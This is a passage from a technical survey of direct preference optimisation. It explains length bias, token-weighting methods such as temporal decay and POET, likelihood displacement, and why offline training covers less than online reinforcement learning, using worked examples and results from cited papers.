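However, part of that correlation arises because log-ratios add up over tokens. When a model samples its own text, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. If it averages 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer will have a log-ratio of around 5 and a 400-token answer around 20, even if the judges did not care about length. The doubling in answer length is therefore better evidence of length bias than the correlation.

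The same arithmetic makes the implicit reward a poor measure of the quality of long reasoning. *LaSeR* (2025) examined 32 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at one competition problem. In every attempt, the total log-ratio rose with the number of tokens, and longer attempts tended to end with higher scores. Wrong solutions to such problems are generally longer than right ones, so picking the attempt with the highest score could favour wrong solutions.

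### Penalties and averages

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, charges each answer $\alpha$ per token before deriving the loss. The charge ends up as an extra term in the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big)\Big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\alpha=0.01$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer starts training with a margin of 1, which reduces the pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. A developer can also shorten answers by raising $\beta$, but among models with the same average length, those trained with the penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. These tests covered one model size and two datasets.

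SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, takes an average instead. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

so an answer no longer gains by accumulating small changes over many tokens. SimPO also drops the reference model and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set margin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, recommends this kind of averaging as a direct remedy for length bias. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed another change to the likelihood and reported answers 10 to 40% shorter.

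A method can average over tokens and still keep the reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, divides DPO's summed log-ratio by the length of the answer and sets $\beta=5$. A token in a 50-token answer then has the same coefficient as in ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$, but a token in a 500-token answer has only a tenth of that. If one wrong number has a log-ratio of −3, it lowers the implicit reward of a 500-token answer by 0.3 under the sum with $\beta=0.1$, but by only 0.03 under the average. Averaging thus removes the advantage of long answers, but it also makes any single mistake in them count for less.

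SimPO can also fail outright. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose answers came from other models. The trained model's answers were less than 2% as long as the original model's and won under 1% of comparisons. SimPO did much better on answers that the model generated itself. In a separate test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 78.5% before preference training to 70.5% with DPO and 57.5% with SimPO. Shao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, although they say they tuned each baseline carefully.

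None of these formulas changes the labels, so if annotators choose longer answers because they are longer, the model can still learn that preference. One remedy is to balance the data. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) separates pairs in which the chosen answer is longer from those in which it is shorter, and samples from both groups when training reward models.

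But it is impossible to tell from the labels how much of the preference for length is a bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that one cannot tell from votes whether an attribute really improves answers or all annotators favour it equally for no good reason. Their method resembles R-DPO but learns the size of the correction, which it applies when one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. On comparisons by 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. By default, it keeps the reference model's rate of long answers, and the developer has to decide whether that rate is right.

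Suppressing length can also create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter model. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed the harm. The experiment used an explicit reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about R-DPO, which applies the same kind of penalty. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that R-DPO and a separate length penalty shortened answers only to a limited extent in repeated rounds of DPO.

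### Why the first tokens may matter more

A model writes from left to right, so each token becomes part of the context for everything after it. The first line of a proof may commit the model to induction, and the first sentence of a reply may commit it to refusing. A poor choice early in the output can do more damage than one in the last sentence, because it can spoil hundreds of later tokens.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how early the difference between chosen and rejected answers appears. They took 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, cut both answers at various points, had two language models complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of the chosen answers scored higher even when the openings were very short. The gap widened with longer openings, but at a slowing rate.

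Shao and colleagues compared three models before and after DPO and found that next-token probabilities had changed most near the start of answers. Later tokens already had high probabilities, up to about 0.9. They take this as a reason to concentrate training on the start. The reason is weak, because the same finding shows that ordinary DPO already changes the early tokens most, even though it weights all tokens equally.

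### Temporal decay

Shao and colleagues' method multiplies each token's log-ratio by a factor that shrinks with its position $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t}\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})}-\sum_{t}\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})}\right).$$

Here $y_{c,t}$ is token $t$ of the chosen answer and $y_{c,<t}$ is the text before it. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO. The researchers generally got the best results with $\gamma=0.98$, which halves the weight about every 34 tokens. If counting starts at the beginning of the answer, token 100 has a weight of 0.13 and token 500 has a weight of 0.00004. The weights of an endless answer would add up to 50, so extra length soon adds almost nothing to the margin.

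This factor is a discount in the sense used in the definition of myopia, and it gives DPO a short horizon of about 50 tokens. (DMPO, a variant of DPO for agent tasks, also uses discount weights.) Shao and colleagues say they want more focus on short-term rewards. They derive an upper bound on the performance lost through the discount, but it is very loose. For 500 tokens and $\gamma=0.98$, the bound is at least 900 times the maximum reward per token, and the largest conceivable loss is 1,000 times that reward.

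In the main results, the method beats DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to general instructions, with a correction for length, and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions. Both comparisons use DPO with $\beta=0.1$. The researchers also report DPO with $\beta=0.01$, which does considerably better. Their method counts positions from the start of the prompt by default, but they also report a version that counts from the start of the answer.

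| AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard win rate (%) | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 47.6 / 42.4 | 53.4 / 56.7 | 53.3 / 59.0 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 49.9 / 45.2 | 57.1 / 65.2 | 57.3 / 63.6 |
| Decay from start of answer | 52.3 / 42.8 | 55.3 / 64.2 | 59.3 / 60.5 |
| Decay from start of prompt | 53.5 / 47.3 | 59.7 / 66.4 | 62.1 / 62.3 |

Counting from the prompt also shrinks every coefficient in the answer, separately from favouring early tokens. A prompt of 114 tokens multiplies them all by 0.1, which is the same as lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01. Some of the headline gain probably comes from this, since DPO with the lower $\beta$ beats the decayed version on Arena-Hard for all three models when decay starts at the answer. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first token of the answer has a weight of about two billionths, so a pair from a long conversation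 contributes practically nothing.

The test of the opposite emphasis has a similar problem. With $\gamma=1.01$, which favours late tokens, scores fell below DPO's, and the researchers concluded that too much weight on late tokens is harmful. But 1.01 raised to the power 500 is about 145, so this setting also makes the coefficients much larger. As with a very large $\beta$, the loss becomes small after very little change to the model. All three models scored within two points of their starting scores on AlpacaEval 2, so they may have learned very little.

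It is also unclear how fast the weights should fall. Exponential decay gave Gemma the best score on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, however, power-law decay, which leaves late tokens more influence, reached 71.2%, against 66.4% for exponential decay. Compared with DPO at $\beta=0.1$, the method made Llama's answers 13% shorter but Gemma's 12% longer.

### Cutting both answers to the same length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues start from what they call the reward-generation gap, a mismatch between what DPO optimises and how well the model then writes. In training, the chosen answer can have a much higher total score than the rejected one even when its opening is barely more probable. When the model generates its own answer, it produces the opening first, and a bad opening can lead to text unlike anything in the training data.

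POET (Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training) cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then applies the usual loss. If the answers have 200 and 350 tokens, training uses the first 200 of each. Answers of equal length are left unchanged. Within a pair, the tokens kept still have equal coefficients. Early tokens get more emphasis across the dataset as a whole, because every pair includes them and fewer pairs reach the later positions.

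This comparison is fair only if what comes after the cut does not matter. Under the token-level theory, the correct way to compare two openings is to add each one's rewards so far to the value $V^*$ of what is still to come. The shorter answer has ended, so its remaining value is zero. POET's justification assumes that the longer answer's remaining value is also close to zero.

| Model trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, without → with POET | Arena-Hard, without → with POET |
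|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 13.9 → 29.5 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 16.9 → 28.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 65.9 → 70.4 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 78.4 → 79.7 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

The AlpacaEval figures are again corrected for length. The gains are large for the two base models, which had received only supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and much smaller for the instruct models. Llama's score on Arena-Hard fell, and its answers were about a fifth shorter. Xiao, Chen and colleagues suspect that such drops occur because judges favour long answers. On GSM8K, adding POET to DPO helped two models and hurt two, while adding it to SimPO helped all four.

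The researchers also tested the assumption by cutting the longer answer, having a model complete it, and checking whether it still ranked the same way against the shorter one. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4 to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the dataset. On a dataset where it stayed the same in 93.8% of pairs, adding POET to SimPO lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.8 points, which the researchers attribute to mislabelled pairs after cutting. However, Mistral gained 15.6 points on the dataset with the lowest rate, 91.4%, so the rate alone does not predict the effect. The researchers argue that the completing model was a poor stand-in in that case.

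### A proof that fails in its last line

Both methods are based on averages over general instructions. A preference pair might instead contain a 600-token proof that is correct until a mistake in its last 20 tokens, and a correct proof of the same theorem.

If the two proofs are identical up to the slip, ordinary DPO handles them well, because the shared opening cancels and the whole update falls on the last 20 tokens. Temporal decay multiplies that update by $0.98^{580}$, or about 0.000008, even when positions are counted from the start of the answer, so almost no training signal from the error remains.

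If the proofs use different wording throughout, the slip gets 3.3% of the rejected proof's total weight under DPO and about 0.0003% under temporal decay. Temporal decay puts 87% of the weight on the first 100 tokens, although they are equally sound in both proofs. Over many pairs, the effects on training of harmless wording should mostly cancel, as they do in ordinary DPO, but there would be almost no signal left from the slip.

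POET's effect depends on which proof is longer. If the correct proof has 650 tokens, the slip stays in. If it has 550, the cut removes the slip, and the rejected answer becomes a sound but unfinished proof. Suppose a correct proof has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the reference model would finish correctly from the cut 90% of the time. The unfinished proof then has a value of 0.955, against 1 for the finished one. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would prefer the finished proof only 51% of the time, but the label comes from comparing the full proofs, where the preference was 73%. Since wrong solutions tend to be longer, the case where the cut removes the slip may be the more common one.

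The mathematics scores do not establish whether this happens in practice. Temporal decay raised Gemma's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 19.4% with DPO to 21.2%. But the training pairs were answers to general instructions, so few of the preferences would have depended on a mistake at the end of a long derivation.

Down-weighting late tokens helps when earlier tokens have already decided the outcome. If a proof goes wrong in its second line and never recovers, the remaining lines cannot change the outcome, so giving them less weight removes noise. The same is true of a reply whose first sentence settles whether the model refuses, or one that ends in padding. But down-weighting hides the decisive error when the outcome is still open near the end, as with a final calculation or the last line of a program. A developer can find out which case applies by cutting the answers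 off at several points and sampling completions, as Xiao, Chen and colleagues did. If completions of the chosen and rejected answers succeed equally often until the last few lines, those lines need their full weight.

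## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it does not ensure that the chosen answer becomes more probable. In the earlier worked example, the log-ratios were +2 and −3. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 would give the same loss, because the gap is still 5, but the chosen answer would be about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference model.

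The probability of chosen answers often falls during preference training, an effect called likelihood displacement. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia 410M on dialogues. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 divides an answer's probability by about 147,000, but spread evenly over 100 tokens, it makes each token only 11% less probable. The run was also long, with five or six passes through the data.

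Some decline follows from arithmetic, because the average log-ratio over answers sampled from the reference model is minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. If both answers in every pair come from the reference model, the chosen ones can gain on average only if the rejected ones lose at least as much. If a developer has already fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, those answers resemble samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio should fall. But chosen answers are often better than what the reference model typically writes, and their average can then rise. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a version of this argument with too strong a conclusion, that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely.

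### When one update lowers both answers

Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO update moves the parameters in the direction $g_c-g_r$. For a small update, the log-probabilities therefore change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\propto\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\propto g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2.$$

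Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the equivalent formulas for probabilities. The chosen answer becomes less likely if $g_c\cdot g_r$ is greater than $\|g_c\|^2$. This can happen only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is 1.6, so the chosen answer changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4. The gap still widens by 1.8, which lowers the loss.

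An answer tends to have a large gradient if it has many tokens or if the model finds its tokens improbable, and it has a small one if the model is already nearly certain of every token. Displacement is therefore more likely when the rejected answer is long or improbable, or when earlier fine-tuning has made the model very confident of the chosen answer.

If a model stored a separate score for every answer, training it on a single pair would always make the chosen answer more likely. Real models, however, share parameters between answers. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied one update to a single pair, and both the chosen answer and another answer with a similar meaning became more likely. When they applied one update to a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this partly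 to semantic correlations, through which an update for one pair also changes the likelihood of answers in other pairs.

### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when both answers in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. The gain often goes to whatever was already most likely. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and a small update pushes one of them down. The table shows how the log-probabilities change, in units of the update's size, if the update acts directly on the model's score for each token.

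| Token's probability | Push down the 1% token | Push down the 90% token |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 6% | −0.74 | +0.15 |
| 3% | −0.77 | +0.12 |
| 1% | −1.79 | +0.10 |

Pushing down the least likely token raises the probability of only the most likely one. The two tokens in the middle also become less likely, although neither was labelled as bad. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. If the update instead pushes down the most likely token, every other token becomes more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this contrast to explain why DPO often works better on pairs sampled from the current model, whose rejected answers are more likely to have high probability under that model.

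At the first token where the two answers differ, DPO raises the preferred token's probability and lowers the rejected token's in the same context. After that, the answers have different contexts, and in the rejected answer's contexts DPO only pushes the probability of that answer's tokens down, so squeezing can occur there.

The model's most likely answer can become more probable even when the chosen answers do too. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 replies to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small instruction-tuned model. They built pairs from five correct and five incorrect replies, leaving out the model's most likely reply. DPO made the correct replies more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, but it also raised the probability of the omitted reply, which had no preference label.

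### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied the problem using single-token replies. They gave models a statement and asked whether the models agreed with it. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then trained it with DPO on one prompt and one pair of replies. In every run, the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

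A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation. It scores each possible next token by multiplying this list by the token's own vector. Suppose the tokens' vectors differ only along one line from agreement to disagreement, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at +2 and "Never" at +3. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is 2 − 3 = −1. If the tokens' vectors stay fixed, the score of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, so the gap widens in favour of "No", as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 2, so an update meant to make the model disagree less emphatically also makes it more likely to agree.

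Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that gained most were variants such as lower-case "yes". Judged only by the chosen answer's probability, this harmless case would look worse than the one in which "No" replaced "Sure".

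For answers of many tokens, their theory also depends on the hidden representations along the way. They add up the representations at every token of the chosen answer to get $S_c$, do the same for the rejected answer to get $S_r$, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

$$\text{CHES}=S_c\cdot S_r-\|S_c\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for one update, with the signs reversed. A higher score means the answers are more similar and predicts more displacement. To test this, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. On UltraFeedback, the chosen answers' log-probability always fell more in the sets with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign earlier in 2024, did not predict displacement.

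CHES partly measures length. The hidden representations of different answers nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues noticed this and used a length-corrected version to filter data.

### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The same researchers then tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more harmful requests. They sampled two replies to each request from the model itself and marked refusals as preferred over compliance, using a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both replies were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

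Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented this, and refusal rates rose instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates fall again. The drawback is that this filtering discards at least 85% of the data. Pairs with two refusals, or with two compliant replies, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, and training on either kind of matched pair alone reduced refusals.

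Displacement in safety training does not always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned several base models of around 7 to 12 billion parameters and then applied DPO with a public safety dataset. The probability of preferred answers fell markedly in the one model for which they plotted it, yet DPO was among the best methods at resisting harmful requests. However, the DPO-trained models refused more innocent requests and gave lower-quality answers. The training data did not come from models that already refused most requests, which may explain why the probability moved towards refusing here but away from it in the other study.

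### Why long reasoning pairs are exposed

Two solutions to a mathematics problem may share most of their text and differ in one calculation. If they open with the same 400 tokens, those tokens cancel in the loss, so the loss does not penalise a fall in their probability. Suppose an update lowers each shared token's log-probability by 0.01, a total of 4. At the step where the solutions differ, the log-probability of the correct version rises by 2 and that of the wrong one falls by 3. Overall, the chosen solution's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 7, so the gap between them widens by 5, as it would have if the shared text had not changed.

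The text after the differing step also matters, because both solutions may continue in nearly the same words. Training then raises the probability of those words in one context and lowers it in a very similar one. The hidden representations will be alike, and almost identical solutions have a CHES score near zero, whereas clearly different answers can score far below zero. Wrong solutions also tend to be longer, which raises the score further. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits is a poor predictor, but they studied answers to general instructions, so their finding is weak evidence about solutions that differ at a single step.

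Pal and colleagues proposed a remedy called DPOP in 2024. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) describes it as adding a term to the loss to keep the chosen answer's likelihood high relative to the reference model. The term penalises the model only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It would apply if the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers had changed by −10 and −15, but not if they had changed by +2 and −3.

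Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead added ordinary next-token training on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the extra term gives each token of a 200-token solution a coefficient of 0.005. DPO's coefficient is 0.05 at the start of training but shrinks as the margin grows, while the extra term's coefficient stays constant.

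Pang and colleagues used Llama 2 70B Chat to sample 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen solutions only | 65.2 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 |
| The same, after four rounds with fresh pairs | 81.6 |

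Under plain DPO the log-probability of chosen solutions fell, and it fell most if the model had first been fine-tuned on them, as the condition on the gradients predicts. With the added term it rose. Fine-tuning alone made the rejected solutions more probable along with the chosen ones. DPO with the added term did much better than either DPO or fine-tuning alone, which suggests that imitating the chosen solutions and pushing down the rejected ones both help. This comparison does not isolate the harm from displacement, however, because the added term is also extra training on correct solutions. The experiments used Llama 2, which is an old model, but Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and Nemotron among the models whose developers added such a term.

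In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a similar term also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates further.

### Competing explanations

Papers from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting explanations of the underlying cause. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the cancelling of the partition function $Z(x)$. Without this term, nothing in the loss stops the pair's total probability from changing. In the paper's example, a reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the only label ranks B above A. Moving to 30%, 40% and 30% fits that label. But 15%, 20% and 65% has the same ratio of B to A, so it gives the same loss, even though C has gained 35 percentage points without appearing in any pair.

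If this is the cause, holding the pair's total steady should reduce displacement, whether or not a method uses a reference model. Im and colleagues add a penalty on changes in the total, computed from average probabilities per token. With DPO, the chosen answers then kept roughly their original likelihood. With SimPO, the likelihood of the chosen answers stayed similar, while that of the rejected answers fell further. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by more than 20% in relative terms. The DPO version also averages over length, so some of its gain may come from the averaging. The explanation gives a reason displacement can happen but no way to predict which pairs it will affect. Holding the total steady would also be a mistake if both answers were poor and the model could produce a better one.

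In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss fits a second problem equally well, in which the KL penalty applies only to answers in the dataset. If some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as every answer in the dataset, the solution to that problem cuts each dataset answer to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The proof shows that the loss permits this solution, but whether training moves towards it depends on the network. Their replacement for DPO, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its reference probability, so $\beta$ doubles if the probability halves. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

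Jian and colleagues argue that the model's initial probabilities and gradients determine whether the chosen answer becomes more likely, so better fine-tuning before DPO should help. They therefore combine fine-tuning and DPO in joint training and penalise cases where the rejected answer has the larger gradient norm. However, in Pang and colleagues' experiment, more fine-tuning before DPO made the chosen answer's probability fall more steeply. Mouiche and Bahi tested a version of fine-tuning designed to make rejected answers less improbable before DPO, and found that the probability of chosen answers still fell just as far.

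A third account predicts that displacement will be concentrated in ambiguous pairs, where the model gives both answers similar likelihoods or represents them similarly. Razin and colleagues found this pattern using CHES. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, argue that filtering out such pairs wastes the information in them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each one raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and combines the results into an update. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) instead uses difficult pairs for supervised fine-tuning, and reports better results on Llama 3 8B than with the added likelihood term.

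*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes displacement to nearly the opposite kind of pair, in which the rejected answer is so poor that the model already gives it a very low probability. The two accounts are compatible if displacement depends on the product $g_c\cdot g_r$. This product is large for ambiguous pairs because the gradients point the same way, and for pairs with an improbable rejected answer because $g_r$ is long.

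Mouiche and Bahi's comparison of remedies supports the idea that improbable rejected answers contribute to the problem. Their own method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor that is near 1 while the answer's tokens are reasonably probable, one half when their geometric average probability is 10%, and about 0.007 as that average approaches zero. The other methods in the table are IPO, which pulls the gap towards a fixed target; Cal-DPO, which pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets; and DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs. All figures are changes in log-probability.

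| Method | Gap | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extra fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The methods that limit how far the gap can grow, or that stop pushing down answers that are already improbable, removed most of the displacement. These results come from a 410-million-parameter model, and the researchers who reported them invented one of the methods. However, they report the same pattern for gating on models of up to 7 billion parameters. IPO does not reliably prevent displacement, since Razin and colleagues saw it with IPO in their one-word experiments.

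### When displacement is harmless or useful

A question usually has many good answers, and a dataset contains only one or two of them. If a model moves probability from the chosen wording to equally good paraphrases, its answers get no worse. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction training, given how well DPO has worked there.

Shi and colleagues go further and argue that a slight fall in the preferred answer's likelihood can help. They trained Command R models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a third loss, trying six settings of each. Higher likelihood for the preferred answers did not reliably bring more wins against GPT-3.5 Turbo. A curve fitted the relationship about a quarter better than a straight line did. Models that gave the preferred answers slightly lower likelihood wrote more varied text and did better on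 open-ended prompts, while higher likelihood went with better recall of facts. This evidence is correlational, and a reward model judged the comparisons.

They also identify two signs that the fall has gone too far. One is a drop in entropy among the ten most likely next tokens, which means the model is concentrating on a few tokens at the expense of those in the chosen answers. The other is a drop in the combined probability of those ten tokens, which makes the text more random and can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer.

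Im and colleagues found that quality can also improve while likelihood falls because a single token can become much less probable. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically around −10. If one token in a 200-token answer is at −10 and the rest average +0.02, the total is about −6, even though the other tokens have become slightly more probable on average. Losing an unusual adjective can be harmless, but in a mathematical solution the outlier might be the number on which the result depends.

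When a correct solution's log-probability falls, the model may have found other correct solutions, or it may have become worse at the problem. Researchers can tell which by sampling new attempts from the model and checking the final answers with a program. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions but still raised accuracy on new problems from 55.6% to 61.8%.

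## What fixed data and limited models cost, compared with online reinforcement learning

Unlike an online method, the original form of DPO never samples from the model it trains, so it uses no feedback on the answers the model has started to write.

### What the data leave open

Coverage is how well the answers in a dataset represent those the trained model might write. DPO compares only answers in the dataset, so an answer that appears in no pair can gain probability without raising the loss, as in Im and colleagues' example. Kim and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and that probability taken from the dataset's answers can go to any other answers.

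Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example. The reference model produces each of two answers half the time and never produces a third. The only label ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the second answer's probability is zero, so a model that produces the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises the loss. PPO cannot reach this solution, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never produces. Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every solution that minimises the DPO loss.

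Real reference models give every string some probability, so this case is idealised. Xu and colleagues saw a weaker version of the effect when they trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although the dataset did not cover that answer.

If a model trained with PPO drifts towards an unfamiliar answer, that answer turns up in its samples. The reward model then scores it, and the KL penalty applies to it. The score may be wrong, since the reward model also learned from a fixed set of pairs. But the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign, so it works on any answer.

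Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem. They assume that the answers in the data come from the reference model, and measure coverage by the smallest $C$ for which

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

holds for every answer and every model that training might produce. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on answers like those in the data, the model from DPO falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The bound for the two-stage method has the same form, but its $C$ only has to hold for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

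If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, which a developer can enforce by clipping them, the model that is optimal for those scores has a divergence from the reference model of at most $2R/\beta$. This is because the optimal model must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. The optimal model's penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence, therefore cannot exceed the extra reward it gains, which is at most $2R$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence is at most 20. DPO has no equivalent limit, because an implicit reward can be accurate on the data and grow without bound elsewhere.

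For text, the guarantee for DPO is too weak to be useful. There are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, so the reference model must give some of them a probability below $10^{-470}$. A model that always wrote the same one of those strings would make $C$ larger than $10^{470}$. The constant for the online method can also be very large, since Song and colleagues show that a modest KL divergence still allows an exponentially large ratio for individual answers. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect online training to do better, but it doesn't establish by how much.

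### Why length makes it worse

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the trained model makes each token of an answer 1.05 times as likely as the reference model does, the ratio is about 130 after 100 tokens and about 40 billion after 500.

Unfamiliar text also tends to lead to more unfamiliar text, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of taking the answer outside what the data cover, and that the answer never returns. After 10 sentences, 82% of answers are still covered, but after 100 sentences, only 13% are. Once an answer is outside the data, the model has to rely on what it generalised from other contexts.

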